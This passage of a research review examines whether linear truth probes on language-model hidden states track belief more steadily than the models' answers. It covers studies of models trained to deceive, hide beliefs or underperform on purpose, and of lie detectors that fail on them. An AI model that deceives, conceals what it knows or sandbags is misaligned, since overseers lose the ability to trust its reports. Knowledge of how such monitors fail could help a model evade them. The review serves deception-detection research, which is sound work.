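| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| OLMo-7B, original | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.07 |
| OLMo-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.54 |
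| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −0.70 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |

P(True) degraded clearly faster than both probes only in the 3B and 8B Llama models. In the Gemma and OLMo-2 models the three readouts degraded at similar rates, and in the remaining four P(True) had the flattest slope. Some of these flat slopes are weak evidence of robustness, because a readout that starts near chance can't get much worse. Haller and colleagues therefore leave the 1B Llama model, whose AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59, out of their comparison of sizes. The slope of exactly zero for Gemma-3-4B may have the same cause.

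The Llama-3.1-70B result is harder to explain away. The model started at 0.98, and its P(True) degraded more slowly than either probe on all four datasets. On MMLU, the slope was −0.92 for P(True), −3.35 for the linear probe and −5.30 for the non-linear one. The largest model tested therefore gave the opposite result from the 8B model, and nobody has shown whether newer models behave more like the 70B or the 8B model.

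These slopes don't show whether a probe classifies a statement the same way after it is reworded, because Haller and colleagues trained a new probe for each version of the text. For example, they trained the probe for statements with typos on other statements with typos. They did this to test whether the hidden states still separate true from false at all. A fall in AUROC therefore means that some of the information is harder to recover, even with a probe fitted to the altered wording. This is evidence against the idea that the model has a firm internal assessment that only its answers distort. A probe trained once, on clean text, would probably do worse on the altered statements.

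Retraining also gives the probes an advantage over P(True), which had only six worked examples in its prompt. This probably explains why negation lowered the AUROC of P(True) but left that of both probes unchanged. A probe trained on negated sentences can classify them, as with the balanced training data of Bürger and colleagues.

Translation lowered the non-linear probe's AUROC without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the model's representation is robust to rewording. On the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, the slopes were slightly steeper than on the full set, at −0.67 for both P(True) and the non-linear probe.

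Typos and stray punctuation are also a poor substitute for paraphrase. Five random character changes can make a sentence as short as "Paris is in France" hard to understand, and a reader who then hesitates isn't being inconsistent. Haller and colleagues say natural rewording would be a more realistic test, but that it is hard to generate paraphrases that are unusual enough and still keep the meaning.

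### What a new prompt does to a probe that stays fixed

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, changed the prompt without refitting their probes. They gave six models multiple-choice questions with two or four options from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and MMLU. Their probes predict which option is correct from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They fitted the probes on a standard prompt, then switched to a minimal one that contained only the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:".

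Changing the format while keeping the questions' wording lowered the standard probes' AUROC by an average of 11.1 points, from 93.4 to about 82.3 (100 is perfect). With the cut-off set to allow 10% false alarms, the share of positive cases they caught fell by 23.7 percentage points.

The target here is answer correctness, not whether the model treats a statement as true. Bakker and Louizos also trained probes to predict the option the model would choose, and most of these probes' scores changed by no more than a few points. The hidden state thus still clearly indicated the model's coming answer when the probe for the correct answer had become worse. The model may have chosen different options under the two prompts, however.

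Some of the fragility seems to come from how researchers fit the probe. Bakker and Louizos built a second kind of probe, which describes each hidden state by its angles to 300 reference examples so that a probe from one model can work on another. When fitted and used on the same model, this probe lost 8.1 points under the minimal prompt. When fitted on a different model, it started at an average score of 89.6 and changed by only 1.1 points, which left it well ahead of the standard probe fitted to the model being tested. Bakker and Louizos tentatively suggest that a model's own probe relies on features that predict well under one prompt and fail under another, and that a probe from another model can't use them.

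*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a more extreme failure in models trained to give wrong answers. A fixed direction for honesty had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on the original wording of TruthfulQA questions, but this fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as translating the question into another language and back, which suggests that the direction depended on the exact wording. The direction was meant to detect dishonesty that researchers had trained into the models, so a truth probe won't necessarily fail as badly, and the medical probes of Mishra and colleagues did not.

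### A hundred invented statements before the question

Reframing leaves the statement's wording alone and changes the assumptions around it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tested this on both answers and probes in 21 models with about 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used true statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and recorded which of them each method accepted. Then they treated a set of other statements as true and measured the retraction rate:

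retraction rate = (true statements accepted before but not after) / (true statements accepted before)

The added statements had no real-world truth value. Some came from fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

To test the model's answers, Dies and colleagues put 100 of these statements before the question and let the model choose between "true", "false" and "neither". With two sets of invented names, the median retraction rates were 51% and 53% for cities and 49% and 67% for word meanings. Statements from fiction led to lower medians, from 17% to 34%. For the probes, the median rates were below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings.

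This is weaker support than it looks for the view that probes read a steadier belief, because the two tests changed different things. In the answer test, the model read 100 strange sentences before the statement, which can alter every hidden state that follows. In the probe test, the model never read those sentences together with the statement. Dies and colleagues left the hidden states unchanged, relabeled the invented statements from "not true" to "true" in the probe's training data, and refitted the probe.

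The gap is therefore between the effect of new text on a model's answers and the effect of new labels on a classifier. A list of unfamiliar claims easily changes the answers, while relabelling some of the training data rarely makes this probe reject true statements it had accepted. This can't show that a probe would have stayed steady while the answers changed, because that would require reading the hidden states after the 100 sentences. When Schouten and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues read hidden states in altered contexts, the probes' outputs changed too.

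The retraction rate also counts changes in only one direction. A probe with more examples labelled "true" should become readier to accept statements, which keeps retractions low. Dies and colleagues report the counts for changes in both directions. These are the resulting shares for true statements, pooled over the 21 models. The main probe is the one that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad developed, with separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither":

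| | Cities | Medicines | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main probe, invented statements relabelled: accepted, then rejected | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Main probe, invented statements relabelled: rejected, then accepted | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| Difference of means, invented statements relabelled: accepted, then rejected | 8.8% | 5.7% | 13.3% |
| Main probe, random vectors relabelled: accepted, then rejected | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |
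| Difference of means, random vectors relabelled: accepted, then rejected | 40% | 54% | 79% |

After the relabelling, the main probe accepted more than half of the true statements it had first rejected. For word meanings, 15% of all its verdicts changed, about three times what the retraction rate suggests.

The last two rows come from a control in which Dies and colleagues labelled random vectors as true. The difference-of-means probe then rejected 40% to 79% of the statements it had previously accepted. They regard this as an artefact rather than real instability in the models, because random vectors shift the averages that the probe depends on. Their explanation is reasonable, but both probes read the same hidden states. By the same reasoning, the other probe's low rate may largely reflect how that probe works rather than stability in the models.

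The answers may also be steadier than their retraction rates suggest. A switch from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction, and 100 nonsensical claims could make "neither" a more likely answer for every statement, which would be a threshold offset. A few retractions are defensible, since one of the statements labelled true was "A violin is a string". The amount of text probably doesn't explain why invented names are more harmful than fiction, since the pattern stayed much the same with 20 or 50 statements and when the baseline prompt contained true statements instead of none.

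### A fair paraphrase comparison

A study could answer this question by scoring one fixed truth probe and one output readout on the same sets of paraphrases, fitting a separate cut-off for each. No published study seems to have done all of this.

Researchers should train the probe only on original wordings of statements that don't appear in the test. Training it on paraphrases, as Burns and colleagues did, would build in some of the consistency that the test is meant to measure. The model's answer should be measured by its yes–no margin, with a cut-off fitted to the same labelled statements as the probe's. The probe score and the margin should come from the same prompt and the same run of the model. Researchers would fix the layer, the probe's direction and both cut-offs before scoring any paraphrase.

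People would have to check that the paraphrases keep their meaning, since a correct change of verdict would otherwise count as an error. It would also help to sort the rewordings into types, such as questions, formal prose and slang, because a type of wording can shift all the scores at once. If s_ij is the score for statement i in wording type j, then

s_ij = a_i + b_j + e_ij

Here a_i is the statement's own level, b_j is the shift that wording j causes in every statement, and e_ij is the remainder. Within one wording type, b_j has the same effect as moving the threshold, so it can change many verdicts but not how the statements rank.

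Researchers could separate b_j from e_ij by counting changed verdicts twice, first with the frozen cut-off and then with a new cut-off for each wording type. Changes that disappear in the second count came from the offset b_j, while the rest came from e_ij, meaning that the wording affected some statements differently from others. If the margin's verdicts changed far more often than the probe's in the first count but not in the second, the output would hold much the same information as the probe but be harder to read. If the probe were still steadier in the second count, that would be much better evidence that the model has a stable assessment and its answers distort it.

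*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measures robustness as the standard deviation of a confidence score across equivalent prompts, averaged over many questions. Like negation error, this measure falls if all the scores shrink. The paper also tests sensitivity, or whether answers with different meanings get different scores. For probes and margins, one could cancel the effect of scale by dividing the spread of scores across wordings of one statement by the spread across different statements.

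Finally, the results should show accuracy and consistency together. For each readout, researchers could report how many statements it classified correctly in every wording, incorrectly in every wording, and differently across wordings. The second count would help identify a model that always says "yes", since it would be consistently wrong about false statements.

The medical experiment by Mishra and colleagues included most of these elements, but its main metric, AUROC, can't show how often the verdict on a given fact changed.

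*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (Mahaut, Aina and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this question with ordinary paraphrases. The researchers tested eight models from the Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 47 billion parameters. They took facts from Wikipedia and made false versions by swapping in another item of the same kind, as in "Victor Hugo was born in China". A language model wrote ten paraphrases of each statement, and about eight remained after the researchers removed those that repeated another or changed the meaning. They also translated the statements into French and Polish.

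Mahaut and colleagues compared a probe, a small neural network that read hidden states, with the probability of the token "Yes", the confidence the model stated, and the average probability of the statement's own tokens. The probe was the most reliable at separating true statements from false ones. They also found that models' confidence often changed when a statement was reworded without changing its meaning, and concluded that models don't always store a fact independently of how it is phrased.

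Their probe was trained on 54,000 labelled statements, while the output readouts used no labelled examples, not even to set a cut-off. They judged reliability by the area under the precision–recall curve, which, like AUROC, depends only on ranking. The probe's lead therefore shows that it separated true statements from false ones better, but not whether it was more or less consistent than the answers.

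## What a disagreement between probe and answer shows about belief

Suppose a probe gives the statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a score of 0.9, and the model answers that the statement is false. The model might believe the statement and conceal this. It might answer "false" to nearly everything because its cut-off for answering "true" is too high. The probe might track something other than truth, such as how plausible a sentence sounds or how many people would agree with it. Or the hidden states might carry two competing signals, one that the probe reads and one that determines the answer.

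These explanations predict different results in further tests. The last column gives the predictions for a test in which researchers shift the hidden state towards "false" along the truth direction before the model's answer is fixed.

| Explanation | Negated and reworded statements | Output with a refitted cut-off | Hidden state shifted towards "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed belief | The probe's verdict reverses under negation and survives rewording. The lies may be just as consistent. | The disagreement remains wherever the model has a reason to lie. | The lie reverses, and the model answers "true". |
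| Misplaced cut-off | The model rejects both the statement and its negation. Rewording may change its answer. | Most of the disagreement disappears. | The answer stays "false". |
| Probe tracks plausibility | The probe may accept both the statement and its negation. Unusual wording lowers its score. | The disagreement remains, mostly on true statements that sound unlikely and false ones that sound likely. | The answer changes little or erratically. |
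| Probe tracks common opinion | The probe's verdict reverses under negation and survives rewording. | The disagreement remains, mostly on popular misconceptions. | The answer changes little or erratically. |
| Two competing signals | Both readouts may be consistent. Which signal determines the answer depends on the context. | Some disagreement remains, with each readout right on different questions. | The answer changes only if it depends on the signal that the probe reads. |

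When a model comes to believe that a statement is false, its answer should move further towards "false" if it answers sincerely, but it should answer "true" if it says the opposite of what it believes. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, this shift in belief moved the answer towards "false".

Consistency alone can't show whether a probe has found a concealed belief or common opinion, since the probe should pass the negation and paraphrase tests in either case. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* acknowledges that truth probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add that a probe fitted to labels may reflect how researchers labelled the statements instead of what the model knows.

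A misplaced cut-off is easier to check, and moving it removed most of the gap for the smallest model that Villuri and colleagues tested. But it can't explain every disagreement. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked only at the half of the statements on which each model's probability of "yes" was furthest from 0.5. On Marks and Tegmark's datasets, a logistic regression probe ranked these statements better than the model's own probability did in all fifteen models, and a difference-of-means probe did so in eleven. Moving the cut-off would not change these rankings.

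A probe and an answer can also disagree when the model has nothing to conceal, so a disagreement can be good evidence that an answer is wrong without being evidence of a lie. In *Legible Failures* (2026), models had to keep track of which items in a prompt belonged together. When a model picked the wrong one of four options, a probe still found the right one 47% to 80% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The paper's warning score is the probe's confidence, with a negative sign when the probe and the output disagree. It separated wrong answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.95. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that switching on the reasoning mode of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model cut its accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8%, while the AUROC of a probe for errors changed by no more than 0.004.

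### Models trained to answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test whether a probe reads a model's belief, researchers need cases in which they know the belief independently. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* is an early attempt to create such cases. The researchers fine-tuned eight models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems with Bob's name, the models accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 12 + 15 = 37. When judging whether one sentence implies another for Bob, they treat any conclusion with a word like "not" or "never" as a contradiction.

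The researchers then fitted probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. The model answers correctly for Alice, so a probe could learn either the correct answer or the answer that the model is about to give, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two. On Bob's prompts they come apart. The researchers measured the result as

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

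The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, and the floor is the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in his prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. In that test its AUROC was 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

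These results came from the middle layers. In later layers, some probes switched to Bob's answers, so whether a probe disagreed with the output depended partly on the layer. It also depended on the type of probe and the variety of wording. When the researchers replaced a single prompt format for Mistral 7B with a mixture of at least ten, the share of the gap recovered by logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%, while the share recovered by a CCS probe fell from 67% to about zero. Ending every format with the same question brought the CCS probe back to 52%. Both kinds of probe had access to the information in the hidden states, so the difference is better evidence about the probes than about the stability of the model's belief.

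The experiment shows that correct answers can be read from a model's hidden states even when the model gives wrong ones. It is weaker evidence that the model believes one thing and says another. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* likens models trained to change their answers based on a name to an opossum playing dead, which deceives predators by reflex, without any belief about what they will think. When the researchers applied probes trained on Bob's labels to Alice's prompts, the probes didn't simply follow the model's output, so the hidden states may carry both Alice's and Bob's answers. That fits two competing signals at least as well as one concealed belief.

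### Probes that follow the expected answer

Training a probe only where a model tells the truth can also have the opposite result. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, had models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the expected answer are identical, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. With a rival, they are always opposite, which means that for any probe fitted on ally trials

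AUROC for truth + AUROC for expected answer = 1

The equation doesn't determine which of the two a probe will follow. In a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to deceive every rival, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 in the final layer. A probe that Jayabahu fitted on both ally and rival trials reached 1.000 on the same hidden states, so the first probe's low score didn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. On Llama-3.1-8B, two probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for truth were 0.080 and 0.986. For most of the model's lies, the first of these probes would have agreed with the answer and the second would have disagreed.

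In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the direction that predicted the truth perfectly made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a version that followed a written instruction to deceive, the same kind of direction moved the rate of truthful answers for one value of the bit between 37% and 52%, while the direction fitted only on ally trials moved it between 16% and 93%. The direction that predicted the truth better thus had less influence on the model's answers, so it does poorly by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard that a model must use a representation for it to count as a belief.

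The prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may just read a stored copy of it. When the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities, a probe could read it only in deeper layers, which makes copying less likely. However, the models no longer deceived reliably in that case.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other features that a probe might follow. They built three datasets in which truth conflicts with a rival feature. In one, earlier examples make the false answer more likely. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the third, only the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction. For example, the model has to put the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scores "(13)" and "[11]". They also had Llama 3.3 70B answer questions both as a normal assistant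 and as characters such as a flat-earther, then placed both answers after the same character prompt. These are the AUROCs for three probes that differ mainly in their training data:

| Training data | Answers after the same character prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare factual statements | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
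| Factual statements in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Chat statements plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All three probes were trained on both affirmative and negated statements, which prevents reversed verdicts on negated sentences. Yet the first two almost always ranked the obedient wrong answer above the disobedient right one. A probe can therefore handle negation and still respond to obedience when obedience and truth conflict. The third probe scored perfectly partly because its training data separated truth from obedience and likelihood. These tests also don't cover every feature that a probe could mistake for truth. On Gemma 4 31B, another probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but had an AUROC of 0.171 on the character answers.

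### Did the test models believe what they denied?

Models trained to hide something seem to offer the clearest test of concealed belief, provided they hold the belief. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, examined seven families of such models and found little evidence of the belief in most of them. Some developers had checked only that their model behaved as intended. One model, trained to treat its user as female and deny knowing the user's gender, still assumed the user was male 23% of the time in new situations.

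A model's admission that it has a hidden behaviour doesn't prove that it has one. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had never learned, Llama-3.3-70B, the basis of many of these test models, admitted to them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers. Two recent Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. If a probe contradicted one of Llama's false admissions, the probe would be right, but the model would not have concealed anything.

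Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. One of the 13 assumes that the user is female and uses this in its reasoning, but denies knowing it when asked. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English. The researchers discarded responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

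Training on such reasoning could teach a model to write about a belief without holding it, so the researchers also tested two kinds of model in new situations. For instance, they asked the gender models to translate sentences into French, where "I was very pleased" takes a different form for a man and a woman. The older Qwen version acted on the assumed gender in 60% of cases, and the newer one in 78%. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. A model can hold a belief without using it every time, but these figures leave some doubt about individual answers.

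The researchers then tested four lie detectors. Two are linear probes. The Apollo probe averages its scores over the tokens in the model's answer, and the Did-You-Lie probe reads the hidden state when the model answers the follow-up question "Did you lie?" The third detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions. The fourth is another language model that judges the full transcript, including the reasoning.

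When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. This held across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. On the 13 trained models, the three detectors that use hidden states or probabilities did much worse. Balanced accuracy here is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest answers that it clears, so 0.5 is chance:

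| | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the Apollo probe's failure looks like the result of a misplaced cut-off. Cooney and colleagues set the cut-offs so that the detectors flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. If the scores for lies and honest answers form two bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 0.75 allows an accuracy of about 68%, but the observed accuracy was 52%. The Did-You-Lie probe has the same AUROC and is already close to 68%. The calculation is rough because these are medians over different models, but it suggests that probes can have the same cut-off problem as answers.

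The drop also has different causes for different detectors. When the researchers prompted a Qwen model that had not been fine-tuned to hide the user's gender, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

The judge that read the transcript scored 0.82 on the trained models, but the test favoured it. Cooney and colleagues accepted a belief as real only if it appeared in the written reasoning, which the judge also read, so the test excluded any belief that showed up only in the hidden states. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so any test set of this kind contains only lies that some method can already detect.

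If these models hold the beliefs, the low scores also show that agreement between a probe and an answer doesn't rule out concealment. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes another reason a probe may not flag a model. Its probe flagged one trained model 100% of the time, but flagged another, which produced justifications for its behaviour, 0% of the time. If the second model accepted its own justifications, it had no contrary belief for the probe to detect.

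### Characters with outdated beliefs

A model playing Darwin may assert that the luminiferous aether carries light waves, which people believed in Darwin's time. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such role-play also changes a probe's scores. For each of ten historical figures and five generic characters, they used 120 false claims that the character would have accepted. They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

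They also tested what the models did with the claims. After a model had asserted a claim, they challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and they separately asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training:

| | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
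| Character training from a written description of the character's outlook | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on bad examples from one narrow area, here harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. The probe figure for emergent misalignment comes from false claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

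After ordinary fine-tuning, the model spoke convincingly in character but gave up most of its claims when challenged, and its probe score hardly changed. Both results indicate that the model was acting. The results of character training are harder to interpret, because the model defended its claims slightly more often than the misaligned model did, but its probe score rose less than half as much. The change in belief would look modest from the probe score alone but large from the model's behaviour.

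Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track coherence or the likelihood of a statement instead of belief, and their results give some reason for this. After they fine-tuned the model to play a character, the outdated claims scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 more than before, so they had already scored about 0.38 in the original model, well above ordinary falsehoods. We would expect this if the probe responds to plausibility, since "the aether transmits light waves" sounds more like science than most false statements do. They also found that the direction separating claims a character would accept from claims it would reject is almost at right angles to the truth direction. This suggests that the probe isn't simply predicting what the character would say, but it doesn't rule out that the probe responds to plausibility.

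Von Klinski and colleagues also object that the researchers put the claims in the user's message, so a model may never have made them itself. Sturgeon and colleagues report that putting the claims in the model's own message didn't significantly change their results.

The most direct link between the probe and the model's behaviour is in single claims. A model defended about 7% of claims with probe scores one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The correlation was 0.21, so the probe score accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether a model defends a claim. The score is related to something that affects behaviour, but it can't predict behaviour well on its own.

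### Inferring a belief from many outputs

Smolin and Wilder infer the belief from many answers instead of equating it with a probe score or a single reply. For the best models, one stated probability achieves over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, so on these tasks the probability a model gives when asked is a good measure of whatever governs its decisions.

The method can also explain an apparent contradiction without assuming a hidden belief. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 60% but refuses a bet that wins two points if the event occurs and loses one if it doesn't. To gain points on average, the model should accept whenever the chance is above 1/(2 + 1), or 33%. But if it always accepts such bets when it puts the chance above 70% and always refuses them below that, one degree of belief still predicts all its answers. The model has only set the wrong cut-off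 for bets. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, the cut-off for prompt j is

z_j = σ(−α_j / β_j)

so a cut-off of 70% corresponds to −α_j / β_j = 0.85. They wrote matching prompts with a bet, a required probability, or costs for the two kinds of error. For the strongest models, they could fit the formula on two of these formats and predict decisions in the remaining one accurately. They could also fit it on two subjects, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and predict decisions in another. A number that predicts decisions in a new format and subject is less likely to be a habit tied to one wording.

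Smolin and Wilder didn't use probes, but researchers could use the same test to decide between a probe and an answer. They could infer the number from some of a model's outputs and check whether the probe score or the direct answer better predicts the rest. In the Canberra case, they might ask the model to plan a visit to Australia's parliament or address a letter to its prime minister. If the model sends the visitor to Canberra while still calling the statement false, the probe predicted its behaviour better than the answer.

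This would not expose a model that told the same lie in every output, since the inferred number would then reflect the lie. Some prompts would have to give the model no reason to lie, or set a task it would do badly at if it acted on the falsehood. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* similarly recommends changing the circumstances to see whether a model's behaviour follows its apparent beliefs or just responds to a cue. The paper also warns that a prompt can change what a model believes, so two conflicting answers may both be sincere.

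### When greater consistency favours one readout

A more consistent readout has a better claim to be the belief only if the rival explanations predict less of that consistency. Bayes' rule makes this exact. If C is the result of a consistency test, then

odds of belief over rival after the test = odds before × P(C | belief) / P(C | rival)

Suppose a probe that reads belief would pass a set of negation and paraphrase tests with probability 0.9, and a probe that reads plausibility would pass with probability 0.15. A pass then multiplies the odds of belief over plausibility by six. If a probe that reads common opinion would also pass with probability 0.9, a pass doesn't change the odds between belief and common opinion. If a scoring formula makes negation error zero for any input, every probe passes the negation test, so passing it is not evidence of belief.

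If the probe remains more consistent than the model's answers after researchers refit both cut-offs, a misplaced cut-off no longer explains the difference. The probe might still be tracking obedience to instructions or common opinion rather than truth. To test this, researchers would need statements on which truth conflicts with each of these, such as correct answers that break an instruction and popular misconceptions that the model normally rejects.

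Consistent answers need the same scrutiny, because a model that lies well also denies a statement, affirms its negation and gives the same answer when the question is reworded. Consistency alone therefore doesn't distinguish a sincere answer from a lie. It is stronger evidence of belief when the model has no incentive to lie and its decisions in other tasks fit the answer. Trusting a probe that contradicted such an answer would require unusually good evidence, including an intervention that changed those decisions in the direction the probe's reading predicts.
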